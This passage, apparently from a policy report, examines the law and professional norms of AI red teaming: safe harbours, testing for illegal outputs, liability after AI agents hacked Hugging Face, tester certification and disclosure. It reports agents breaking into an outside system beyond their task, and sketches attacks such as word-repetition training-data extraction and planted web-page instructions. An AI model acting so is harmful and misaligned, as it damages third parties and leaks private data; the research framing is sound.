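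Terms of service are a more immediate obstacle. They commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or produce harmful content, which is what red teamers try to do. The developer can enforce them without a court, because an automated filter can flag the prompts and suspend the account. A penetration tester whose client becomes hostile may lose the contract, but a researcher without an account can't continue the study. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could closely reproduce frames from well-known films.

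In the 2024 review of exemptions from section 1201 of U.S. copyright law, supporters asked for one covering research into bias and other harms in AI. The Register of Copyrights advised against it because the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access, and an exemption from the ban on circumvention would not remove them.

These problems mainly affect independent researchers. The evaluator hired by Calder, the fictional AI developer, can write an exception to the terms of service into its contract, but an uninvited researcher has no contract with Calder except those terms.

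### Safe harbours for AI research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by 23 experts including Longpre, Kapoor and Klyman, proposes two commitments for AI developers. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if the researchers followed rules on avoiding harm and disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from losing their accounts for the same work. Traditional security research has rarely needed the technical commitment, because researchers can often buy the product and take it apart at home.

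Developers can fairly object to the technical commitment because a researcher's prompts can look just like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or explain suspensions to users and offer an independent appeal. A developer that decides who counts as a researcher can exclude its critics, and Longpre and colleagues considered developers' own researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because they aren't independent of the company's interests.

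Seven companies were uneven in implementing the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, according to a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI cited in MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. The report found that some companies paid researchers for finding flaws, but few offered "concrete protections for good-faith research practices". A bounty protects researchers less than a safe harbour does, since it usually covers only the targets and methods in its rules.

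HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in 2026 as a standard text for organisations to adopt. An organisation that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, promises not to take legal action over it, and grants limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also promises to support researchers if someone else makes a claim over authorised work. With a shared text, researchers don't have to interpret a different promise from every company. HackerOne says its earlier version for ordinary software is widely used.

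The framework applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Its promise may stop the developer from suing, but it doesn't bind prosecutors or a company whose website an AI agent breaks into during the research. An analyst quoted by MSSP Alert therefore seems too optimistic in suggesting that security firms following the framework would avoid much of the AI-related liability if something went wrong.

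### Outputs that are illegal to make

A developer cannot give a red teamer permission to commit a crime. If a red teamer tests whether an image model will produce child sexual abuse imagery and the model does, the red teamer may have committed an offence by making the image, and another by keeping it as evidence.

In November 2025 the British government proposed a defence for "authorised testers", who could include technology companies and child safety charities, according to BBC News' *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. In a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, the government explained that without such tests, developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix works.

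The proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a delegated power, meaning that a minister must make regulations that permit relevant organisations to do this work, so acting responsibly doesn't by itself give an independent researcher a defence.

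A new offence in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes authorisation more important. Anyone who makes or possesses a thing "made or adapted" for creating child abuse images could go to prison for up to five years. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. An ordinary general-purpose model probably falls outside it, but an evaluator who fine-tunes a model to test whether it can be made to produce such images might be adapting it for that purpose. The Act has defences for the intelligence agencies, for the regulator Ofcom, and for anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The last defence might cover a red teamer, but relying on it would be risky because they would have to prove it at trial. Directors who consent to their company's offence are also liable.

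Without authorisation, testers can use indirect methods. For example, they can check whether an image model produces sexual images of adults and whether it can depict children, without ever combining the two. This shows that the model has both capabilities, but not whether its safeguards would block the combination.

Testers have more legal room with other kinds of illegal output. They can test for fake intimate images with the help of a consenting adult. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information useful to a terrorist, but it allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which can include academic research. That flexible defence suits bomb-making instructions better than abuse imagery, because people who want the images would be tempted to claim falsely that they were doing research, and the images may depict real children. A list of authorised testers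 is restrictive, but it seems justified for abuse imagery.

### When the model under test does the damage

Legislators wrote the hacking laws with human intruders in mind. After AI models attacked third parties' systems during tests in July and August 2026, lawyers disagreed about whether these laws apply to the companies that ran the tests.

Cohen and colleagues think a developer could be criminally liable in the United States. They rely on a CFAA offence that applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that giving a capable model a hacking task with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could amount to recklessness. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers without further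 direction from him.

This argument has a gap, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access must still be intentional. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's machines, though he failed to foresee how much damage it would do, whereas OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack a simulated target. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat the agents' intentions as the company's, or show that particular employees knew enough about what the agents were doing and let it continue. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

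British law has much the same problem. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to gain access, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do such harm should become an offence. It adds that the next company will find it harder to argue that the consequences were unforeseeable. The British government has so far concentrated on learning about such incidents. On 19 October it tabled an amendment meant to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

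Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first civil suit after the Hugging Face hack, suing OpenAI in a California court on 29 September 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers, or causing others to access them, without authorisation. Its complaints include OpenAI's decisions to disable its agents' cyber safeguards and to give them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

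LASST relies on a California law that took effect in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the law prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove knowledge under the state's computer crime law, so it alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. An alert that OpenAI's staff received in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, could matter a good deal to that allegation.

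LASST must also explain why it has the right to sue. California's computer crime law gives that right to the owners of the computers or data, so LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and alleged that it had diverted work and resources to respond to the incident. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss as grounds for a doctors' association to sue. But the new AI law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and staff time at an advocacy group does not easily fit that wording. Hugging Face would have a more direct claim. The court hearing LASST's case appears not to have ruled by early December.

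The law's wording, "developed, modified, or used", could cover both the developer and an outside evaluator that runs the test. If Calder's model escaped from its evaluator's practice network, a victim in California might sue both, and neither could defend itself by blaming the model. Their contract would then decide how they divided the damages. Assigning most of the cost to whoever controlled the part that failed, such as the network isolation, would make sense. But a large claim might bankrupt a small nonprofit evaluator before it paid, so the victim would also need a way to recover money from the developer or an insurer. An evaluator should check whether its policy covers the unplanned acts of an AI agent, particularly if the insurer wrote it for human testers.

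Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, along with the risk assessment, the containment measures and the names of those who approved it. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Legal risk has increased because an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

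### Could safe harbours protect careless people?

The British government fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover, according to The Record. Mishcon de Reya similarly says that a bad actor could pose as someone trying to keep systems secure. The security industry replies that several countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, have less restrictive laws and haven't reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals. The lack of such reports is fairly weak evidence, but courts can usually weigh a person's claim to be doing research against what they did, such as demanding a ransom.

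Careless people are harder to deal with because they may be sincere. If good faith were enough, a safe harbour could protect an evaluator who never checked whether a fictional company's name belonged to a real one. The Justice Department's definition is better because it also requires research to be designed to avoid harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably not meet that definition, since nobody at OpenAI was accessing Hugging Face's computers to find and fix their flaws.

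A safe harbour can also give the developer too much protection if the developer alone judges who acted in good faith. The developer could honour the promise for researchers with flattering results and suspend the others. The independent appeal that Longpre and colleagues propose addresses this, although an appeal that takes months won't help a researcher with a deadline.

How much legal protection a tester gets should probably depend on how much damage the tester could do to outsiders. Someone who types prompts into a public chatbot and reports the results privately can hardly damage anyone else's computer, so protecting them broadly carries little risk. If an evaluator runs hacking agents with their safeguards off, which could damage thousands of computers, the developer may reasonably promise not to sue over the developer's own losses, but the evaluator should remain liable to outsiders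 and carry insurance.

### Keeping findings out of court

A red-team report that documents a danger is written evidence that the developer knew about it. If the danger later harms someone, that person's lawyers will want the report. Companies therefore have a reason to put red teaming under attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications out of court if their purpose was to get or give legal advice.

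In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke say American courts would probably extend privilege to red teaming directed by a lawyer who needs the results to advise on legal compliance. No court had ruled on this when they wrote. They recommend two tracks with different teams, one for legal risk and one for ordinary testing. Target did something similar after its 2013 breach, and a court protected the investigation that its outside lawyers had directed.

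Hiring a tester through a lawyer doesn't by itself protect the tester's report from disclosure in a lawsuit. In 2020, a judge ordered Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach at the bank, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. A developer that routinely tests its models before release could have to hand over its test reports for the same reason. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so opposing lawyers can question employees about what the model did even if those employees learned it only from a privileged report.

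Privilege harms safety mainly through what a company must do to keep it. According to Eichen and colleagues, the company should restrict the report to employees who need it for legal risks, and the safest course is to disclose nothing to regulators or the public. Sharing a summary may expose the rest of the report. This advice may be sound for a defendant, but following it would keep warnings from other developers whose models have the same weakness, and perhaps from some of the company's own engineers.

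CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. CMS also warns that knowledge gained from red teaming could help show that a product was defective under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But a company that avoids testing can still be liable for a danger it should have foreseen, and skipping required tests would itself break the AI Act.

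The contract can protect real legal advice without hiding the tests. For example, a memo from Calder's lawyers on whether a finding exposes the company to lawsuits could stay confidential, while the evaluator sends its transcripts and findings to Calder's engineers as an ordinary report.

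## Certification of testers and firms

Few clients can judge a penetration tester's skill themselves, so many rely on certificates. A certificate is informative only if an examiner can test the skill the job needs, which is the third condition behind penetration testing's norms.

Certification can apply to a person, a firm or a method. A certified person has demonstrated certain skills to an examiner on one occasion. A certified firm has shown that it trains and supervises its staff and protects its clients' data, although a client may still get the firm's weakest tester. A certified method sets out the steps of a test, but a tester with little talent can follow every step and still find nothing.

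### Examinations for penetration testers

The training company OffSec offers the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certification. British employers told Knowles and colleagues that they valued it for its rigour. OffSec gives candidates access to a lab and asks them to break into live machines. The supervised exam lasts 23 hours and 45 minutes, according to Coursera, and candidates then have another 24 hours to submit a report.

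OffSec originally awarded the OSCP for life. According to OffSec's *Everything you need to know about the OSCP+*, people who pass from November 2024 onwards also receive an OSCP+, which expires after three years. They can renew the OSCP+ by passing a recertification exam or another qualifying exam, or by completing a continuing education programme. Anyone who lets it lapse keeps the OSCP, so a client who sees the plain OSCP on a CV can't tell whether the tester passed last year or ten years ago.

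CREST, a not-for-profit body founded in Britain in 2006, examines individual testers and accredits firms. According to CREST's *CCT APP FAQs*, its advanced exam for application testers has an hour of multiple-choice questions, a two-hour written scenario on assessing and reporting risk, and a three-hour practical. A pass is valid for three years. Candidates sign a code of conduct and a non-disclosure agreement when they book.

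Until 2024, CREST candidates took a six-hour practical exam in a hotel, using their own laptops and tools. They now take it at a commercial test centre on a virtual machine with no internet access, though they can upload files beforehand. CREST says the new version covers a wider range of skills. The change also gives everyone the same equipment, but makes the exam a little less like the job, since working testers choose their own tools and look things up.

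### Firms and the CHECK scheme

CREST reviews a firm's service delivery, security, workforce and governance before accrediting it, according to *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The National Cyber Security Centre's CHECK scheme covers firms that test British government systems, and sets rules for the firm, its people and its methods.

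To join CHECK, a firm needs Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certificate for basic security controls, on every system that holds customer data. The Cyber Scheme's *CHECK Infographic 4* (2025) says the firm must also submit two recent test reports by its proposed team leader. All the firm's testers need government security clearance.

For years, testers qualified for CHECK by passing approved exams. Team leaders have also needed a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council since 31 March 2025, and team members since 31 March 2026. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* warned that anyone without a title by the deadline would no longer be eligible.

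Cradduck (2025) writes in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* that the title covers ethics, professionalism and continued learning as well as technical skill. An exam pass that was valid when the tester applied for the title counts for the next three years, even if it expires during that time. CREST's passes also last three years, so a tester could go almost six years between technical exams, although Cradduck expected more detailed rules on renewal.

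NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires testers to give priority to the areas of greatest risk and to test each agreed threat against every major component. If a customer excludes a critical system, the firm must find another way to assess it, for example by comparing its software versions with lists of known flaws. The report must also state any restrictions the customer imposed. Under these rules, Northvale's tester would have had to assess the old payroll server without attacking it, and Northvale's directors would have read about the exclusion.

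A CHECK firm's contract must allow the firm to give the NCSC a copy of the report. According to Cradduck, the NCSC now reviews more reports, and a team leader whose report falls short may lose CHECK status. Testers must also keep doing CHECK work and attend at least two NCSC events a year.

### The 2020 exam leak

In August 2020, files bearing the name of NCC Group, a British security firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some looked like CREST exam papers. CREST suspended its two Certified Tester exams for up to a month while it reviewed them, according to Vumetric's *CREST cancels two UK infosec accreditation exams* (2020).

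CREST hired an investigator from outside the security industry, who interviewed 22 people in confidence. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that 25 of about 400 files had content that caused concern. These included "brain dumps", notes that candidates write from memory after an exam.

In August 2021, CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. It held the firm "vicariously responsible" but found no sign that any candidate had gained an advantage. Nobody has established who posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal*. NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's requirements and noted that the investigation found no evidence that the firm knew about or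 condoned the breaches.

CREST imposed new security and process requirements on NCC Group but did not expel it. CREST also decided to make member firms declare what is in their training material. Some people in the industry wanted tougher action. CREST had already angered others in May by refusing to publish the investigator's full report. According to Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021), CREST's reason was that witnesses had given information in confidence. The security consultant Brian Honan told Muncaster that the industry lacked accountability for individuals, firms and certification bodies.

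The people involved had agreed to CREST's rules, yet the breaches became public at least six years later, and only because someone put the files online. Exam bodies can change their questions more often, but they rely heavily on candidates and employers to keep those questions secret.

### Whether certified testers find more

Employers value the OSCP, but that is weak evidence that its holders find more flaws, because employers seldom learn what a tester missed. Better evidence would come from a study that gave certified and uncertified testers the same systems, with flaws known to the researchers, and counted what each group found. The study would have to allow for experience, because CREST aims its advanced exam at people with at least five or six years in the job, who would probably do better than beginners even without a certificate.

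CHECK testers had passed approved exams, but the NCSC's quality reviews found that too many of their reports were "tool output dumps", according to Cradduck, writing for the testing firm Pen Test Partners. This suggests that people who can break into a lab machine may still hand a client raw scanner results, and that reviewing testers' reports catches problems that exams miss. It doesn't show that uncertified testers would have done better.

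The same question arises when outsiders assess the security of AI companies. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, ask for studies of whether such assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well have fewer incidents.

### Two CREST standards on AI

In 2026 CREST introduced two kinds of AI accreditation with similar names. The first, announced on 28 July (Simpson, 2026), is for firms that use AI in their own security work. It adds company-wide requirements for responsible AI use and an annex on AI-enabled penetration testing. CREST's research found that 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI, and 85% expected clients to demand more openness about it.

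According to Poireault's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026), this accreditation is optional, but CREST can enforce its terms through its complaints and discipline process. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to receive it. An accredited firm may be good at supervising an AI agent that attacks a payroll server but know nothing about jailbreaks.

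The accreditation for testing AI itself followed on 25 August. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), it covers firms that test systems built on generative AI and large language models. CREST assesses the firms' technical expertise, staff competence, methods and tools, and the evidence behind their conclusions. Like Sinha and colleagues, it wants testers to examine the whole system, including the model's instructions, data sources, memory and tools, and other systems that act on its output.

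Applicants must hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. The requirement makes sense for a firm hired to find out whether a shop's chatbot leaks customer records, but it fits poorly with virologists who test whether a frontier model would help someone culture a pathogen, since they would have to qualify in a trade they don't practise.

Individuals can get certificates too. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers the wider field of AI assurance, which includes audits and bias tests as well as red teaming. According to DSIT, some existing certificates could demonstrate competence, but their quality was hard to establish. None came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks whether certifiers are fit to certify. DSIT thought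 the AI Governance certificate from IAPP, a professional association, might teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs, but a governance certificate is poor evidence that the holder can get past a model's safeguards.

### Britain's plan for a profession

DSIT estimated that 524 companies in Britain sold AI assurance and that the sector employed about 12,500 people. It considered three ways to improve the quality of their work.

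DSIT rejected certifying methods for the time being. Good practice was still emerging, so a certificate might imply a consensus that didn't exist, and firms would find it harder to change a certified method as they learned more. DSIT also cited a survey in which certifying security products under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and an AI test could be out of date by then.

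DSIT also thought it was too early to accredit firms widely, because they offered such different services that few general requirements would fit them all. It saw more promise in certifying or registering individuals, but thought it premature to set up a regulator and professional standard immediately, because nobody had settled which combination of skills the work needs. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained their auditors in-house, because little outside training was useful in practice and the relevant courses were expensive.

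The roadmap's main result so far is a consortium chaired by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT. In its first year, the consortium is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different roles need, and map the information that assurance firms need from clients. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls these the building blocks of a future certification scheme. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium has not decided whether to certify or register people. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, and its successor may change the plan.

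### Standards for a single test

Government AI institutes have started to publish guidance on running tests, but they do not certify anyone. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published best practices for outside evaluators. Much of the document is meant to stop evaluators from fooling themselves. For example, an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only the questions used for tuning. The network therefore suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the tasks, and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score.

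The network also asks evaluators to keep full logs, record the model version and settings, and note whether safeguards were on. It asks them to check AI graders against human judgement on a sample of answers, search transcripts for cheating, and report any signs that the model recognised the test. An inspector could verify most of this from the evaluator's files. But the network's document doesn't cover red teaming, how to interpret results, or which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritise.

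Gekker and colleagues want more demanding specifications for red teams that attack AI companies. These teams would test the developer's security rather than the model's behaviour, by imitating people trying to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or sabotage its training. The specifications would set the team's expertise, size, starting access and permitted tactics, and the length of the exercise. They would vary with the attacker, from persistent criminals to the best-resourced states. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully simulate those states.

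The paper calls for these requirements to be stated in concrete terms, including person-years of elite expertise and a budget, because a vague standard lets a company underfund the exercise and still claim to comply. It leaves the figures to whoever writes the specifications. The experts consulted for the paper ranked this project second for cost-effectiveness among all the priorities. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and could profit from the idea.

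The approach would also suit tests of a model's behaviour. Calder's two red teamers have 40 person-days between them. If a specification called for 200 person-days to imitate a well-funded criminal group, readers could see that Calder's test fell short, whatever certificates the red teamers held.

### The argument over examining AI red teamers

Supporters of certification begin with the difficulty buyers have in judging providers. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* notes that companies buying AI security tests had no independent way to check whether the provider understood the technology. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, told Tarre that a provider can offer such tests without being able to carry them out well.

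An entry-level exam could be useful without identifying the best red teamers. It could ask a candidate to plant instructions on a web page and trace what an AI agent does after reading them. It could also ask what can be concluded from 3,000 harmless answers, or include a transcript in which the model cheated to test whether the candidate notices. These skills change slowly, and people who lack them can produce badly misleading reports.

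The strongest objection is that attack methods become outdated within months. The UK AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models six months apart. At that ratio, a candidate who needed ten minutes to jailbreak the easier model might need nearly seven hours for the harder one, more than twice the length of CREST's practical. Examiners who kept the old model would be testing outdated skills, but if they switched they would have to guess at a new pass mark. A three-year certificate issued in December 2023 would only now be expiring, even though it predates models that reason at length before answering.

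A jailbreak exam would also be easy to leak. A candidate with notes from a network exam still has some work to do, whereas anyone can copy and paste a working prompt.

Examiners could avoid part of this problem by building their own targets. They might train small open models to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, with a different trigger for each candidate to find. Because the examiners would know the right answer, they could keep the difficulty fairly steady and measure how often candidates miss a real danger. But planted flaws may differ from those that arise in ordinary training, which is the weak point of the comparison with penetration testing. A flaw in a lab machine is often the same flaw that penetration testers find at their clients. CREST examines candidates on known vulnerabilities, but a frontier evaluator's most important job may be to find a failure nobody has described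 yet.

Certification is also difficult because AI red teaming requires several kinds of expertise. Judging whether a model's advice would help with a pathogen takes a biologist, and judging whether the model could break into a company takes an experienced penetration tester. Testing whether a model deceives its users takes someone who can design experiments when the model may detect that it is being tested. A general exam could cover only what these jobs have in common, but buyers might take it as proof of competence in all three. CHECK deals with a milder version of this problem by requiring each team to have the right mix of expertise for the target. Separate AI exams would be possible, but a biology exam might have few candidates, and the examiners would have to show them dangerous material.

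Certificates can also shut people out. Britain's proposed legal defence for security researchers would have excluded nearly all of them because so few hold the required accreditation. CHECK requires testers to have security clearance and work for an approved firm, which is reasonable for tests of government systems but would exclude most of the independent researchers who test AI models. Even a voluntary certificate can become compulsory in practice if large buyers put it on their procurement lists.

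These objections seem to rule out a long-lived general certificate in attacking models. They are much weaker against a modest exam in experimental method and statistics, as long as nobody presents it as evidence of skill in biology or jailbreaking.

### Certifying conduct

Another possibility is to certify how evaluators behave. CHECK already does much of this for penetration testing, and many of its rules have a plausible counterpart for AI. The AI versions on the right are suggestions.

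| CHECK rule | Possible rule for AI evaluators |
| --- | --- |
| Certified security on systems that hold customer data | The same for systems that hold transcripts, working jailbreaks or access to unreleased models |
| The report lists what was in and out of scope, and the customer's restrictions | The report lists the harms tested, the model version, the safeguards and the developer's restrictions |
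| If the customer insists on an unsuitable test, the report records the firm's advice | If the time or access is too limited to support the developer's claim, the report states this |
| The firm tells the customer before using extra tools | The evaluator tells the developer before giving the model extra tools or network access |
| The firm removes what it left on the customer's system | The evaluator removes whatever the model left on any system, including an outsider's |

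Such rules avoid most of the objections to an exam. A duty to keep logs doesn't go out of date when a developer patches a jailbreak, and it applies equally to biology and cyber tests. An independent researcher can keep good records and admit the limits of their work with little effort, though certified security could cost more than one person can afford.

Good conduct can't replace skill. An honest evaluator might try 3,000 rewordings of one feeble jailbreak, log them all and report that none worked. A specialist would see from the log that the test was weak, but a minister or a customer reading the summary probably wouldn't. Some duties also require technical knowledge. For example, a rule to check invented company names would have helped Irregular only if someone there knew where to look.

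Conduct rules also need an enforcer who reviews testers' work. CREST's code didn't stop the breaches of 2012 to 2014, whereas the NCSC can read CHECK reports and act on bad ones. A body that certified AI evaluators would need a similar right to see their reports, which developers may want to keep confidential.

For now, Calder could ask the firm for evidence of good conduct and each person on the team for evidence of recent, relevant work. The NCSC's requirement of two recent reports is a reasonable model. An evaluator whose earlier clients kept everything confidential would have nothing to submit unless those clients agreed to release redacted reports.

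## Disclosure of what a test finds

The fourth condition behind penetration testing's norms is that someone can fix the flaws it finds, and reporting a flaw does the most good when this is true. Who may learn about the flaw depends on how the tester found it. Northvale pays its testers for their findings, so the report belongs to Northvale, and the testers normally may not publish any of it, even after the repair. A researcher who buys the same ticketing software and finds a flaw in it at home has not agreed to keep it secret and may publish it within the limits of the law. The rules of coordinated disclosure developed to persuade such researchers to wait before publishing.

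When AI developers and evaluators disagree about publishing test findings, both can claim to be following security practice. A developer that wants confidentiality can cite the norms for hired penetration testers, and an evaluator that wants to publish can cite those for independent security researchers.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the 1990s, many hackers immediately published every detail of the flaws they found on Bugtraq, a practice that became known as full disclosure. Its supporters argued that vendors ignored flaws until customers heard about them. Vendors replied that publication helped criminals exploit flaws before anyone could install a fix.

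The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a government-funded body at Carnegie Mellon University, had been passing researchers' reports to vendors since 1988, according to *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. In October 2000, it announced a compromise on Bugtraq (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It would still withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw, according to Government Technology.

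CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains why CERT/CC may publish a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Other people often find and publish the same flaw, and researchers who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw feel they have to go public to force the vendor to act. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It warns vendors before it publishes, and it publishes their statements even when they dispute its assessment.

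Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work in between, such as confirming the flaw and developing a fix. Most published flaws also get a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. CERT/CC prefers to let vendors assign numbers to flaws in their own products, but will assign them itself if a vendor declines. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as whether the attacker needs an account.

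Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set the best-known deadline. When it started in 2014, some fixes were taking more than six months, according to Willis (2020). It gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In 2021 it added up to 30 days for users to install the patch. For flaws that attackers were already using, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* allowed only seven days, plus a three-day grace period. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. A chip maker might finish a fix long before phone makers include it in their updates, and phone makers who see an early notice know to ask for the fix (Willis, 2025).

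In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was replacing the "90 + 30" rule because of AI. Attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days gives users a false sense of security. Several people are also more likely to find the same flaw, and Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Silvanovich concludes that vendors must fix flaws faster and either get patches to users sooner or protect users in some other way until the patches arrive.

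### How a deadline gives the finder bargaining power

A finder who promises to stay quiet until there is a fix gives up most of their influence over the vendor. Customers don't know about the flaw, so the vendor loses little by delaying, and its engineers can work on something that sells. If a publication date is set, the vendor has to weigh fixing the flaw now against explaining to customers why it didn't.

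The vendor must also believe that the finder will keep to the date. A standing policy is more convincing than a one-off threat, which can sound like extortion and which the vendor may hope to negotiate away. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* recommends that finders and vendors declare their policies in advance to avoid surprises. It also lists a vendor's silence, bad faith or denial of the flaw as reasons to publish early.

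Google Project Zero (2019) reported that vendors had fixed 1,629 flaws within 90 days and 238 more within a 14-day grace period, together 96.9% of the total. The other 60 became public without a patch. The team had earlier tried coordinated disclosure without a deadline and found that vendors responded less well.

These results are encouraging, but they lack a comparison group. Some early figures also exaggerate the effect. Google (2015) reported in February that vendors had fixed 95% of one group of flaws within 90 days, but the group included only flaws that Project Zero had both reported and seen fixed since 1 October 2014. Flaws that took much longer than 90 days to fix would still have been open and so left out of the count. Google is also harder to ignore or intimidate than a researcher working alone.

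A disclosure deadline works best when the vendor can fix the flaw in time and the finder is willing to publish if the vendor doesn't. Both conditions are less certain when the flaw is in an AI model.

### The training data that ChatGPT repeated

Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, followed the security researchers' rules closely. They asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" for ever. The model repeated it several hundred times, then began producing unrelated text, a shift the researchers call divergence. A small part of that text came word for word from its training data.

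OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers checked the model's output against nine terabytes of text, mostly from the web. They counted a match only when at least 50 tokens in a row, about 38 words, were identical. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages. An automated search found phone numbers or email addresses in nearly a tenth of the outputs they checked.

The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days before publishing, citing Project Zero's policy. OpenAI blocked the attack, but the general problem of divergence remained, and the researchers had a second attack. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model on 1,000 examples of continuing a text, which undid much of its training to behave like a chatbot. The strongest version of this attack produced training data in more than 23% of attempts.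 It looked harder to block than the first, and doing so would probably require significant changes to the service.

Google released its Gemini models after the first attack became public. Sinha and colleagues cite the same weakness in these models as an example of poor coordination, though Nasr and colleagues describe the leaks as rare. Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the resulting tokens came from training data, and these traced back to 23 documents.

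Poor communication between companies is also an unlikely explanation, because six of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind. Gemini's developers may not have talked to them, but Google hardly needed a coordinator to tell it about the problem. Google also had nothing to patch in 2023, because the attack hadn't worked on any other commercial model the researchers tried, and OpenAI's remedy applied to OpenAI's product. It would have helped more if Google had tested for divergence in general before release and treated any leak as a reason to delay.

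### Flaws without a complete fix

Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have studied small changes to images that fool image classifiers for more than a decade, but have made little progress in defending against them. Sinha and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has a few similar problems. One is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, which save time by predicting what they will do next and can leak secrets through the traces of wrong predictions. Nobody can remove Spectre entirely from existing chips, so the industry blocks specific attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out, and adds further layers of defence.

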